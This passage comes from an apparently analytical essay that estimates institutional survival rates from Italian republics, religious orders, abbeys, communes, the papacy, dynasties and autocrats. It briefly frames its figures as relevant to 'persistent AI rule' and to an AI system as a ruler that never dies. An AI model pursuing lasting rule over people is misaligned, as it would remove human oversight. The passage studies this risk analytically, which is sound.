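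| Padua | 1138 | 1318 | 180 | Capture by the Carrara; Venice took the city in 1405 |
| Ragusa (not counted) | 1358 | 1808 | 450 | Conquest by France; a closed nobility had ruled since 1332 |

All eleven republics were still governing themselves after 100 years, seven (64 per cent) after 200 years, and three (27 per cent) after 400 years. All of the original eight lasted 100 years, six lasted 200 and two lasted 400. If Milan's republic ended in the 1330s, as Rao's turning point suggests, eight of the eleven lasted 200 years.

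The results change much more if temporary losses count. Genoa put itself under the king of Naples from 1318 to 1335, and lords and foreign powers held Lucca for nearly all the years from 1314 to 1369. If a republic counts as ending the first time a single lord or foreign ruler holds it for ten years, even if the citizens later recover it, then ten of the eleven reach 100 years, about five reach 200, and none reaches 400.

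Venice's republic was unusual in how long it went without interruption. The first known mention of a commune of the Venetians is in a document of 1143, so by the rule used for the other cities, its republic lasted 654 years, less than Genoa's or Lucca's. The traditional figure of eleven centuries also includes the early, princely doges. But no lord or foreign power held Venice between 1143 and 1797, so on the stricter count it outlasted all eleven other cities by a wide margin.

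Becoming an oligarchy took power away from most citizens in these cities, but it did not end any city's independence. If it counted as the end of a republic, the Venetian Republic would have lasted only about 150 years.

### Eighty-one cities that governed themselves

Stasavage (2014), in *Was Weber Right?*, studied a larger group of cities, chosen by size rather than fame. He recorded when, if ever, each of the 173 western European cities that had reached 10,000 inhabitants by 1500 gained and lost autonomy. A city counted as autonomous if its own inhabitants chose its government and that government had some control over taxes, defence, or the city's legal and economic affairs. By this test, 81 of the 173 cities were autonomous at some point.

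Thirty of the 81 were in Italy. Sixteen of these had lost their autonomy by 1400, 21 by 1500 and 27 by 1600. The eleven republics in the table fell at about the same rate, with six gone by 1400, eight by 1500 and nine by 1600. This suggests that the choice of cities did not distort the table much, although the two groups are not independent, since most of the eleven are presumably also among the thirty. The three Italian cities still autonomous in 1600 were probably Venice, Genoa and Lucca.

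Across all 81 cities, autonomy lasted 341 years on average. A quarter of the cities lost it within two centuries, and another quarter kept it for more than five centuries. If the risk of losing it had been constant over time, with the same average, about 44 per cent would have lost it within two centuries. The cities therefore seem to have been unusually safe when young, as states do in Kemp's and Seshat's data, and missing cases could again partly explain this. A town that lost its independence early and stayed small is not in the sample, and most of Epstein's 300 city-states were small.

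Stasavage also dates a city's loss of autonomy only from a lasting intervention by outsiders, so a city that a local family captured could stay on his list as long as no outside power stepped in.

His figures also show that 11 of the 20 autonomous German cities kept their autonomy until after 1799, compared with one of the 30 Italian ones. Many of the German cities were nominally subject to the emperor, and may have lasted because the empire was too weak to absorb them but strong enough to deter their neighbours. Someone who picked precedents for durability alone would choose these cities over most Italian republics, but their constitutions are much less famous than Venice's.

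A republic could last a long time without doing well. Stasavage used population growth as a rough measure of economic growth, and found that newly autonomous cities grew faster than cities under princes but later grew more slowly. The change came after 108 years in the version of his model that compares each city with itself at other times, and after 160 years in a version without that comparison. He illustrates the second version with two cities that both start with 30,000 people. The autonomous city peaks at about 65,000 after 250 years. The city under a prince overtakes it after 327 years and reaches about 85,000 after five centuries.

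The raw averages show the decline starting later. Cities in their second century of autonomy grew by 42 per cent per century, compared with 27 per cent for cities without autonomy, and their growth fell to 15 per cent only in the third century. The slowdown appears in both analyses, but its exact timing depends on the model.

Stasavage attributes the slowdown to the merchants who ran these cities, who protected their own property but kept newcomers out of their trades. In his account, the same practices helped the cities at first, when the merchants were good at what they did, and hurt them later, when growth needed new people and new industries. He tested whether the cost of new fortifications against cannon could explain the slowdown and found no evidence that it did. But he did not measure the barriers to newcomers, so his own explanation is also unproven.

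### Whether small states were easier to destroy

Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, used maps of every European state between 1100 and 1790 to test the common explanation that city-states died out because gunpowder and large armies made small states impossible to defend. He counted as a state any organisation that had most of the armed force in a territory, could tax that territory, and did not share a ruler with another territory.

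The average state more than doubled in size between 1400 and 1790, but only because a few states became enormous. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790. Small states were also more likely to survive. Among states that had already lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th percentile. This relationship stayed the same over the centuries in which warfare changed.

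Abramson argues that small states survived because they had money. Before the mass armies of the French Revolution, a rich city could hire soldiers and buy cannon as easily as a king could. But many of the small states he studied were in Germany, inside the Holy Roman Empire, so their survival may partly reflect the same protection that the German cities enjoyed.

These findings make it less surprising that Venice lasted, but they do not explain why it did. From the early fifteenth century Venice ruled a large part of north-eastern Italy, so it was far bigger than the typical state. Also, a city that accepts a local lord as its ruler remains the same state in Abramson's data. Milan, for example, survived as a state for centuries after it stopped being a republic.

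According to Epstein, the pressure on the Italian republics came overwhelmingly from one another. Until about 1200 they expanded mainly at the expense of rural nobles. Then their borders met, and each could grow only by taking land from a neighbour. Republics ruled their subject towns badly because the merchants and landowners who made the laws used them to exploit those towns. The Florentine historian Francesco Guicciardini thought anyone who had to be a subject should prefer a prince, since "a republic oppresses all its subjects".

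### The lagoon, the trade and the constitution

People usually credit Venice's long life to its site, its wealth or its constitution. If any of these explanations is right, other cities with the same advantage should have lasted longer than cities without it.

The lagoon protected Venice from armies, but conquest was only one of the competing risks. Of the eleven republics in the table, four lost their self-government to conquest and seven to a lord, and water gave little protection against a lord who came from among the citizens. Mantua had lakes on three sides but still came under the Bonacolsi family and then, in 1328, the Gonzaga, who kept it for almost four centuries. Comacchio, south of Venice, also stood in a lagoon and lived from the salt trade until the Venetians burned it in 932.

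Access to the sea did not help much either. In Stasavage's sample, sea ports kept their autonomy for 16 years longer than other cities, with a standard error of 59 years, so the true difference could easily be zero. Cities on navigable rivers kept it for 113 years longer, but this may only reflect the many German cities on large rivers.

Wealth does not explain Venice's survival either. Abramson reports that Venice's revenue in the fifteenth century was 60 per cent higher than France's. But the della Scala lords of Verona had twice the tax income of England in the fourteenth century, and they lost their state to the Visconti in 1387. Florence, Genoa and Pisa were also rich trading cities. Amalfi, south of Naples, had grown rich by trading with the Arab world and had its own duke, and an observer in 1050 would probably have picked it as the likeliest to survive. Epstein thinks the southern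 cities looked far better placed for independence then than the northern ones. The Normans had taken Amalfi within a century.

Many cities shared parts of the Venetian constitution. Genoa had doges from 1339 who were supposed to serve for life, but rivals kept driving them out. In many cities, especially in northern Europe, outgoing magistrates chose their successors, which kept power within a small group. In Siena, a law of 1287 reserved the highest office for merchants and men like them, and that regime fell in 1355.

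### Whether Venice's constitution was different

Defenders of Venice can reply that its institutions mattered in combination. They are right that no other Italian city combined so weak a doge, so large a closed nobility, and so many councils watching one another. The stricter count also supports them, because lords took power in most of the other republics but never in Venice.

Epstein himself treats Venice as an exception, but he attributes its constitution's success to social conditions. Elsewhere, an old warrior nobility with land in the countryside fought the merchants for control, but in Venice the nobles were the merchants, and industrial workers were few and weak until late in the Middle Ages. Because the ruling class had shared interests, it could agree on rules that stopped any one family from taking over. Venice also treated its mainland subjects less harshly than Florence did.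 After a coalition of European powers crushed its army in 1509, peasants on the mainland rallied to its side, and it recovered the core of its territory within a few years. If Epstein is right, a founder who copied Venice's councils would not get the unity that made them work.

The timing gives Epstein some support. According to *The Golden Age of Mercenaries*, Venice and Florence were about equally stable around 1200 and diverged sharply in the middle of the thirteenth century. Venice did not begin to close its Great Council until the end of that century, so the closure cannot have caused the divergence. But the Venetians had begun to limit the doge's powers before 1200, so those limits could have helped.

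Florence and Genoa later tried something similar. In 1494 the Florentines expelled the Medici and set up a Great Council on the Venetian model, and in 1502 they appointed a head of government for life, rather like a doge. A Spanish army brought the Medici back in 1512. Genoa closed its nobility in 1528, after two centuries of coups and foreign rulers, and then kept its republic for 269 years. But it also allied itself in 1528 with Charles V, who ruled Spain and much of the rest of Europe, so its new stability may have come from his protection. With one success and one failure, and a foreign power involved in both, these cases don't show whether such institutions make a republic stable.

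Venice also had some lucky escapes. In 1310 a group of nobles tried to seize the city, but a storm delayed their reinforcements from the mainland. In 1379 the Genoese captured Chioggia, inside the lagoon, and Venice was close to defeat until 1 January 1380, when a Venetian fleet returned from raiding in the eastern Mediterranean. If either event had gone differently, Venice would be one more row in the table, with a lifespan of about 170 or 240 years, and people would probably cite Genoa instead.

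### What would separate design from luck

Historians could learn more by counting attempts to seize power. Venice defeated several plots against its government, including one by a doge, Marino Faliero, who was beheaded in 1355. If the constitution protected the city, plots should have failed more often in Venice than in cities of similar size and wealth. To make that comparison, historians would need a list of all the plots, including obscure ones in towns that a lord soon took over.

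A fair comparison of constitutions would also count each one's years from the date a city adopted it. The republic of Genoa was 430 years old when it closed its nobility, and Lucca was about as old when it narrowed its own. Counting those earlier centuries toward closed government would make it look far more durable than it was, since only republics that had already survived that long could close their nobility so late.

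Accidents can help researchers separate causes because they happen regardless of how well a city is governed. *Earthquakes, Religion, and Transition to Self-Government in Italian Cities*, by Belloc, Drago and Galbiati, uses earthquakes between 1000 and 1300 this way and finds that they delayed the change to self-government in cities where the bishop ruled. To test the effect of Venice's constitution, researchers would need an accident that led some cities, but not other similar ones, to adopt a constitution like it.

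A study would also need many cities. Suppose a Venetian-style constitution halves the yearly risk of losing self-government. By a standard formula for comparing survival rates, the study would need about 65 republics that had ended, half of them with such a constitution, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If only a tenth had one, it would need about 180. Stasavage's 81 cities would be enough only in the first case, and hardly any of them had a constitution like Venice's.

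## Religious orders, monasteries and communes beside the papacy

Historians can compare Venice with dozens of other Italian cities, but there has been only one papacy, so anyone who wants a base rate for its survival must first decide what kind of institution it is. It is one of a handful of senior bishoprics that date from the Roman Empire. Like a religious order, it depends on celibate men, who must recruit their successors rather than raise them. It also grew out of a small community of believers in a large city, and people have founded thousands of such communities. All three descriptions are accurate, but they give very different base rates.

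### The other ancient patriarchates

After the Council of Chalcedon in 451, the bishops of Rome, Constantinople, Alexandria, Antioch and Jerusalem outranked all others in the Christian church. Christians came to call them patriarchs. All five offices still exist after nearly 1,600 years, so the papacy's age is not unusual in this group.

The five patriarchates were already unusually large or revered in 451. The bishop of Carthage led several hundred bishops in Roman Africa at the start of the fifth century but was never made a patriarch. By 1076 Pope Gregory VII was complaining that Africa no longer had the three bishops needed to consecrate another. Aquileia, in north-eastern Italy, did get a patriarch, who ruled the region of Friuli as a prince from 1077 until Venice conquered it in 1420. A pope abolished the office in 1751. Adding Carthage and Aquileia would make the count five survivors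 out of seven, but that sample is no fairer, since those two come to mind only because they ended. A fair sample would include every bishopric of similar importance in 451.

The other four patriarchates also kept much less independence than Rome did. Alexandria, Antioch and Jerusalem came under Muslim rule in the seventh century, and Constantinople followed in 1453. The Ottoman sultans then removed patriarchs of Constantinople from office roughly a hundred times. Five churchmen now hold the title of patriarch of Antioch, and none lives there. The papacy's survival is therefore ordinary within this group, but its holder's continued independence is exceptional.

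### How long religious orders last

A religious order is an association whose members take vows and live under a common rule. The best-known estimate of how long orders last is in *Vie et mort des ordres religieux* (1972), by the Jesuit Raymond Hostie. *Ciclo di vita degli istituti religiosi* (2017), by the church historian Giancarlo Rocca, sets out Hostie's scheme and the objections to it. Hostie thought an order needs 10 to 20 years to form and at least twice as long to consolidate. It then grows for about a century, holds steady for another, and declines for 50 to 100 years. He put the whole cycle at 250 to 350 years.

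Hostie reached this range by setting aside cases at both ends. In describing the first stage, he assumed that the project did not collapse straight away, so the range leaves out orders that did. He knew that the Benedictines, Franciscans, Dominicans, Augustinians and Jesuits had all lasted longer than the range, but he treated them as exceptions that had reformed themselves or had remarkable founders. The range therefore describes orders that became established and later died out. He also studied only men's orders, because he assumed that women's orders imitated them.

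Reviewers objected that he had treated an order like a living body, which ages on a schedule. Rocca counts about 370 religious institutes that disappeared between 1960 and 2010, many of them less than a century old, which fits such a schedule poorly. Nearly all of the 370 were congregations, the type of institute that flourished in the nineteenth century. He infers that types of religious life rise and fall, and that an institute founded late in the life of its type will close early. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that fewer Catholics wanted to join any type of institute. The count also can't be converted into a hazard rate without the number of institutes that were open in 1960.

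Raymond Fitz and Lawrence Cada, two American members of the Marianist order who drew on Hostie, came closer to a base rate. They estimated that 76 per cent of the men's orders founded before 1500, and 64 per cent of those founded before 1800, had died out by the 1970s. Many died out around the same time. According to Fitz and Cada's article in Review for Religious (1975), total membership of men's orders fell from about 300,000 just before the French Revolution to under 70,000 after the Revolution and the state closures that followed.

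An order can also survive with very few members. CARA (2015), a Catholic research centre in Washington, counted 116 men's institutes in the United States in 1970 and 131 in 2015. Over the same years their total membership fell by 58 per cent, from almost 42,000 to fewer than 18,000.

### Abbeys that stood for centuries

The strongest evidence against pessimism about institutions comes from Benedictine monks, who follow a rule that Benedict of Nursia wrote in the sixth century. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) covers every Benedictine abbey for men that had ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland, starting in the eighth century. The 133 abbeys had lasted 604 years on average.

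The researchers then made the count stricter. They ignored the years before 1000, when a distinct Benedictine way of life had not yet formed, and counted an abbey that closed completely and later reopened as two. This left 150 cases with a mean life of 463 years and removed 14 abbeys that had ended by about 1000, after an average of 171 years. Putting those 14 back would lower the mean to about 438, so the result does not depend on leaving them out.

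Their figures for the causes of closure are:

| What happened | Abbeys | Mean life in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Still open | 25 | 287 |
| Closed by choice | 6 | 540 |
| Outside force, such as the Reformation or a state closure | 79 | 568 |
| Mismanagement, including debt, indiscipline and lack of recruits | 20 | 387 |
| Turned into another kind of religious house | 11 | 313 |
| Lost control, for example to a hostile takeover | 9 | 325 |

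The abbeys in this table existed for a combined 69,400 years or so and closed 125 times, a hazard rate of 0.18 per cent a year. The listed companies that Daepp and colleagues studied disappeared at about 32 times that rate. Much of that gap comes from mergers, so it is fairer to compare failures. Rost and colleagues attribute 40 of the closures (the last three rows of the table) to the abbeys' own governance, or 0.058 per cent a year. Bankruptcy and liquidation ended about 0.46 per cent of the companies each year, about eight times the abbeys' rate.

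These abbeys are therefore a counterexample to the claim that human institutions always decay within a few generations. Sixty-four of the 133 opened in the high Middle Ages, between about 1000 and 1200, and only one of those, at Eichstätt, closed within 200 years. Of the 51 that opened before 900, at least 15 closed within 200 years, some because of Hungarian raids.

Of the 64 houses, 63 lasted 200 years, but only about 45 would have done so at the average hazard rate. The gap is large enough that one should ask which houses could get onto the list. The high medieval abbeys may have been unusually secure when young. Another possibility, which Wand raised about states, is that the shortest-lived cases left too little trace. The study covers abbeys, meaning independent monasteries, so it would not include a few monks who settled in a valley and gave up after ten years.

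Modern records suggest how many such attempts there may have been. The sociologist Patricia Wittberg reports in *Preserving Our Story* that Catholics have founded at least 200 new religious communities in the United States since 1965. Nearly half of those that existed in 1998 were gone about two decades later, and the typical survivor has ten full members. These communities belong to the same church as the abbeys, and many take similar vows, so neither the church nor the vows are enough to ensure that a new community survives.

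### The monks' rules and their protectors

Rost and colleagues credit the abbeys' long lives mainly to how they governed themselves. A candidate lives in the monastery for some months, then spends a year on probation and three more under temporary vows, before the monks vote on whether to admit him for life. The monks also elect the abbot and decide on major business. Monks from other houses inspect the abbey, which helps when an abbot and his monks are enriching themselves together. The researchers argue that companies could learn from this careful selection, internal voting and outside inspection.

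The conclusion may be right, but the study has no comparison group. It includes only monasteries with roughly the same rules, so it can't show how long similar monasteries with different rules would have lasted. It excludes Benedictine nuns because they were governed differently, but that difference would have made them a good comparison.

The study allows a rough comparison, because some abbeys turned into collegiate churches, whose clergy could own private property and lived under looser rules. Rost and colleagues treat this change as a failure of discipline, and list 17 such churches, which lasted 340 years on average, with a hazard rate of 0.29 per cent a year. The stricter abbeys did better, but the looser houses still outlived almost every company. Like the abbeys, they had endowments of land and belonged to the same church. The comparison suggests that land and protection contributed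 a good deal to the survival of both, but only tentatively, because there are just 17 cases and these churches inherited buildings and income from the abbeys they replaced.

An abbey's protectors could also close it. France had annexed German land west of the Rhine, and in 1803 a law of the Holy Roman Empire allowed the princes who had lost it to take church property as compensation. Some had started doing so before the law passed. Of the 68 abbeys in the study that had survived until then, 48 closed in 1802 and 1803. At the average rate of closure, about one of the 68 would have closed every eight years. By the end of 1812 only nine were open, eight in Switzerland and one, a Scottish monastery, in Regensburg.

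Those 48 closures, more than a third of the closures in the study, followed from one political settlement. The 133 abbeys are therefore much weaker evidence than 133 independent trials. If the French wars had come two centuries earlier, the same rules would have produced a far lower average. The researchers also concede that the abbeys' wealth may have helped turn rulers against them, in which case some of the 79 outside closures were partly the monks' own doing.

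Nine of the 48 later reopened. They could do so because Benedictines had survived elsewhere and could send monks, and because some rulers, notably Ludwig I of Bavaria, wanted them back. An institution that holds final authority has no larger body above it to inspect or restart it. This was largely true of the papacy and would be true of persistent AI rule.

### American communes

Communes in nineteenth-century America had much less protection, as most had no wealthy church supporting them. Their members pooled their property and labour, usually on a farm. The anthropologist Richard Sosis examined 200 of these communes and found that 39 per cent of the religious ones were still operating after 20 years, compared with 6 per cent of the secular ones.

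In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) studied 83 communes to find out why some last longer than others. A commune fails if too many members live off the work of the rest. On their theory, demanding rules and rituals keep out people who are not committed, which helps the remaining members trust each other. They counted the requirements each commune placed on its members, such as giving up alcohol or meat. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but the number of requirements made no difference among secular communes.

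The finding is suggestive, but a commune that lasted fifty years had time to add rules and leave records of them, while one that broke up after two years may have done neither. Members may also accept strict rules because their commune is doing well.

One pair of communes comes close to a controlled comparison. The Harmony Society, a group of celibate German Protestants, built the town of New Harmony in Indiana and sold it in 1825 to the Welsh reformer Robert Owen. Owen's secular community, using the same buildings and land, broke up within about two years. The Harmonists moved to Pennsylvania, where their society outlived its founder by more than half a century and dissolved in 1905 with only a few members left. But the groups differed in much more than religion. The Harmonists had by then worked together for twenty years, while Owen admitted almost anyone who came.

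### How far the choice of group changes the answer

The next table gives yearly hazard rates calculated from these counts, assuming that each rate was constant and that the orders' average founding date was 1200.

| Comparison group | Yearly hazard rate | Half-life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five patriarchates since 451 | no endings | unknown |
| Men's orders founded before 1500 | about 0.2% | about 375 years |
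| Benedictine abbeys | 0.18% | 385 years |
| New Catholic communities in the United States | about 3.5% | about 20 years |
| Religious communes | 4.7% | 15 years |
| Secular communes | 14% | 5 years |

The secular communes ended nearly 80 times as fast as the abbeys. The purpose of the comparison can help determine which rows to use for the papacy. The top rows are more relevant to whether there will be a pope in 2126, because the papacy is already ancient, rich and established. The lower rows are more relevant to someone founding an institution, who is in the position of Rome's first-century Christians, then one small religious group among many. Such a founder cannot count on the security the papacy later gained.

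The figures for orders and abbeys also measure only existence, not power or purpose.

### Four orders that lost different things

Four famous orders show that an institution's existence, power and purpose can end at very different times. The founding dates of the first, second and fourth come from *Eras and Life Cycles of Religious Life* (2016), a timeline by NACMS, a Marianist study centre in Ohio. The last row applies the same test to the papacy.

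| Institution | Began | End of power | End of main purpose | End of existence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Templars | 1119 | 1307 | 1291 | 1312 |
| Teutonic Order | 1190 | 1525 in Prussia, 1809 in Germany | about 1386 | still exists |
| Hospitallers | by 1113 | 1798 | still care for the sick | still exist |
| Jesuits | 1540 | 1767 | 1773, resumed in 1814 | 1773, restored in 1814 |
| Papacy | first century, by tradition | 1870 | still leads a church | still exists |

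The Templars were knights under monastic vows who protected pilgrims and defended the crusader states. They lost most of that purpose in 1291, when Acre, the crusaders' last major stronghold, fell. They still had castles, estates and a banking business across Europe. In 1307 Philip IV of France, who owed them money, arrested all the Templars he could find in his kingdom. Pope Clement V, under pressure from Philip, dissolved the order in 1312, but the king of Portugal moved its Portuguese property and some of its men into a new Order of Christ.

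The Teutonic Order began as a hospital for German crusaders outside Acre. In the thirteenth century it conquered Prussia, then a pagan country on the Baltic, and went on to fight the pagan Lithuanians. Its purpose of fighting pagans largely disappeared when Lithuania's ruler accepted baptism in 1386, but the order kept its state for another 139 years. The order had elected its heads for more than three centuries when, in 1511, the knights followed its rules and elected Albert of Brandenburg as grand master. He became a Lutheran, and in 1525 he turned the order's Prussian lands into a duchy for himself and his heirs, under the king of Poland. He had captured the state but gave up the order's name.

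Knights who rejected Albert's decision carried on in Germany, where the order held scattered lands until Napoleon abolished it there in 1809. It survived in Austria and gave up its knights after the First World War, according to *Everything Old Is New Again*, an article on a Catholic website. It is now an order of priests, brothers and sisters. The NACMS timeline lists the Teutonic Knights as disbanding in 1561, when their branch in Livonia, further up the Baltic coast, broke up. A researcher who copied that date would give the order a life of 371 years instead of more than 830. Kemp had some reason to leave the order out of his database of states.

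The Hospitallers ran a hospital for pilgrims in Jerusalem and later also took up arms. After losing the Holy Land, they ruled Rhodes from about 1310 to 1522 and Malta from 1530 until June 1798, when Napoleon took it within a few days. They no longer rule territory or fight wars, but they still provide medical care, the older of their two purposes, around the world. They have their headquarters in Rome and maintain diplomatic relations with more than a hundred states. They still answer to the pope in some matters. In 2022 Pope Francis dismissed their government and gave them a new constitution.

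The Jesuits ran missions in and around Paraguay that housed more than 100,000 Guaraní at their height, but they never had a state. Spain expelled them from its empire in 1767, and six years later the Bourbon kings persuaded Pope Clement XIV to suppress the whole order. Catherine the Great of Russia, who was not a Catholic, refused to publish the pope's decree, so some Jesuits carried on in her lands until Pius VII restored the order everywhere in 1814. A database could record the Jesuits as one order that is 486 years old, or as two orders, the first of which lasted 233 years. Recording two would be better for studying what can destroy an order, and recording one would be better for studying whether a purpose can survive.

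The historian Schmiedl (2011) thinks being flexible about their work helped religious orders get through periods of restriction. The Hospitallers and the Teutonic Order fit this well. But the Templars also changed their work, from guarding roads to running a bank, and their wealth made them a target for robbery.

### The papacy by the same test

The pope's authority inside the church was growing when the papacy lost its territory in 1870. Two months before Italian troops entered Rome that September, a council of bishops declared the pope infallible when he formally defines doctrine.

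The papacy as a government should be compared with other churchmen who ruled territory, nearly all of whom lost it. The patriarch of Aquileia lost his in 1420, the Teutonic Order lost Prussia in 1525, and the Hospitallers lost Malta in 1798. Almost all of Germany's prince-bishops lost theirs in the 1803 settlement that also closed the abbeys. In Europe, only the pope and the bishop of Urgell in Spain are still heads of state. The pope rules Vatican City, and the bishop shares the role in Andorra with the president of France.

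The papacy came close to a longer interruption. French troops occupied Rome in 1798 and took Pius VI prisoner, and he died in captivity in France the following year. Many people expected him to be the last pope. The cardinals could not safely meet in Rome, so they elected his successor in Venice under the protection of Austria, which had taken over the city after the Venetian Republic fell.

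## Dynasties, dictators and what removing death would change

Pius VI lost Rome to a French army about eighteen months before he died. If he had died first, historians would say that old age ended his rule there, and nobody would know how soon the French would have removed him. Researchers have sorted thousands of rulers by how they lost power. Their figures are more useful than the lifespans of states for studying a ruler that might never die, such as an AI system, because they show how often rulers died in power and how often they lost it some other way.

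### Chinese dynasties and their emperors

A dynasty is a line of rulers from one family, and perhaps the simplest institution designed to outlast a ruler. *Collective Weibull behavior of social atoms* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2012) lists the lengths of 31 Chinese dynasties. They lasted 98 years on average, with a median of 55 years, and the longest, the Qing, lasted 295.

They fitted these lengths to a Weibull distribution, in which the hazard rate at age t is

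h(t) = C·m·t^(m−1)

The hazard is constant if m is 1, rises with age if m is above 1, and falls with age if m is below 1. For the Chinese dynasties m was 0.999, an almost constant hazard. For 28 Egyptian dynasties it was 1.42, so the hazard grew by about a third each time a dynasty's age doubled. The researchers then pooled the two countries, got 1.15, and suggested that dynasties age, although the Chinese figures on their own show no sign of this. They justified the pooling with tests that found no significant difference between the two sets, but with about 30 dynasties in each, such tests can easily miss a real difference.

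The Chinese list also omits some early failures. The researchers start from 221 BC, when the Qin dynasty unified China, but leave out the Qin itself, which fell after about 15 years. They also leave out the Sixteen Kingdoms that fought over northern China in the fourth and early fifth centuries, nearly all of which lasted less than fifty years. Adding these 17 cases would lower the average from 98 years to about 74.

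Individual emperors' reigns were much shorter than dynasties. *Here today, gone tomorrow*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, found that reigns from 221 BC to 1911 ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years. That is a hazard of about 6.9 per cent a year and an average reign of about 14 years, so a dynasty of average length on Chen and colleagues' list would have had about seven emperors. How long an emperor ruled did not depend on his age when he took the throne. If old age had ended most reigns, emperors who took the throne late in life would have had noticeably shorter ones.

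The overall risk of an emperor's reign ending could stay roughly constant even if his risk of a coup falls as he settles in, because his risk of dying may rise at the same time. Two thousand years is also a long time to treat as one period. According to Broadstreet's *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism*, Chinese rulers' reigns grew significantly longer between the seventh and tenth centuries, and rulers became much less likely to be overthrown, mainly because members of the elite fought each other less.

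The political scientist Yuhua Wang found that the emperors who ruled longest presided over weakened states, so a long reign was not a sign of strong government (research described in the Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power*). The elite overthrew five of the last 12 Tang emperors, even though the dynasty is famous as a golden age.

The evidence on Rome is less settled. *Brittle power* (Khmaladze, Brownrigg and Haywood, 2007) found a constant hazard among Roman emperors too, but *Efficiency of Exponentiality Tests Based on a Special Property of Exponential Distribution* (2016) reports that several standard tests reject a constant hazard for the 76 emperors from Augustus to Theodosius I. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) finds that an emperor's risk of a violent death was high when he took power, fell for 13 years and then rose quickly. With the eastern emperors included,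 about two in three died violently, so old age caused only a minority of deaths, whichever of these findings is right.

### What a king's heir did for his safety

In Europe, the rule of succession made a large difference to how long kings lasted. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. When an aging king has no clear heir, his supporters have little reason to stay loyal, because they expect a fight after his death and may start it early. Naming an heir settles who comes next, but gives the heir a motive to seize the throne and the connections to do it. Under primogeniture, where the eldest son inherits, the heir is usually young enough to wait, while under agnatic seniority, where the throne passes to the king's next brother, the heir may well die before the king if he waits.

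The last two rows of this table are calculated from their figures by dividing the number of endings of each kind by the total years the monarchs reigned.

| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Average reign in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Share overthrown by rivals at home | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Yearly hazard of overthrow | 0.7% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
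| Yearly hazard of all other endings | 3.9% | 4.1% | 4.7% |

The other reigns ended mostly in natural death, and some in foreign conquest, death in a foreign war or voluntary abdication. The combined risk of these endings was nearly the same under all three succession rules. Kings under primogeniture reigned longer almost entirely because rivals overthrew them less often.

Kokkonen and Sundell also compared each state with itself before and after it changed its succession rule, and still found the hazard of overthrow about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. They made this comparison to address the objection that only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture.

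Their evidence that primogeniture helped states survive is weaker. Of the 19 states that used it throughout, 10 still existed at the end of the period, while none of the 11 that never adopted it did. But one of the 11 is Anglo-Saxon England, which the Normans conquered in 1066, when few European states had primogeniture. States had to survive long enough to adopt it, just as the Italian republics had to survive long enough to close their nobility.

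Royal deaths were also dangerous for everyone else. In OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022), a colleague of Kokkonen and Sundell describes how successions led to both civil and international wars. Kokkonen and Sundell tested this for civil wars in 28 states over 800 years, according to the abstract quoted in Ken Opalo's blog post *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020). They looked at natural deaths because the timing of those deaths isn't chosen for political reasons. Successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, and primogeniture reduced it. A ruler who never died would spare a country these wars, but a clear rule of inheritance already did so to a considerable extent. However, primogeniture sometimes put children on the throne. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* notes that election and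 inheritance by brothers supplied adults who were readier for battle.

*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) offers a different explanation for long reigns. Rulers in western Europe and the Islamic world had reigns of similar length in the eighth century, but Christian kings then began to last longer than Muslim sultans, which Blaydes and Chaney attribute to feudalism. Kings depended on local lords for soldiers and had to bargain with them, which gave the lords something to lose by rebelling, whereas sultans relied on armies of imported slaves.

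The evidence for this is mixed. In Kokkonen and Sundell's data, monarchs in states with a parliament were overthrown at about half the rate of those in states without one, but the difference disappears when each state is compared with itself over time. China also fits the theory poorly, because its emperors had no representative institutions yet held power about as long as European monarchs, by Wang's count in Broadstreet's *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*.

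### How modern autocrats leave office

For the modern period, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, analysed a database of national leaders up to the end of 2016. They grouped leaders by the size of the winning coalition, the people whose support a leader needs to stay in power. In the group with the smallest coalitions, which includes juntas, absolute monarchies and other harsh autocracies, the 310 leaders lasted 5.2 years on average, with a median of 2.4. Coups, revolts and other irregular removals ended 46 per cent of these tenures, and the regime's own procedures ended 24 per cent. Another 13 per cent of leaders died in office, and foreign powers removed 8 per cent. In the most democratic group, leaders lasted 3.1 years on average and 95 per cent left by regular means.

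When autocrats are removed, their colleagues are usually responsible. Kokkonen and Sundell cite work by the political scientist Milan Svolik, who found that most departures of authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2008 were unconstitutional, and that insiders arranged more than two-thirds of those.

Regimes tend to outlast their leaders. Barbara Geddes estimated in 1999 that modern military regimes last about nine years on average, personal dictatorships about 15 and single-party regimes about 23. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz later studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime usually survived. A dictator's death therefore usually does not free a country, at least at first.

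An autocrat's risk of removal falls with time in office. For leaders with the smallest coalitions, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated an m of about 0.5 in the Weibull formula, counting only removals by domestic opponents. That makes the hazard after 25 years a fifth of what it was after one year. But when they separated the ways of losing power, the risk of regular removal fell steeply while the risk of a coup or revolution stayed roughly constant.

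Rulers can also reduce the risks they face. Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt (2021), in *Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer*, studied leaders from 1875 to 2015 and found that presidents with authoritarian ambitions who abolish term limits stay in office more than 40 per cent longer. Some of those presidents were presumably strong enough to last anyway. Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while democratic leaders still average about 55. He attributes the rise mainly to longer lives and to dictators' better methods of holding on to power.

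### Taking one risk away

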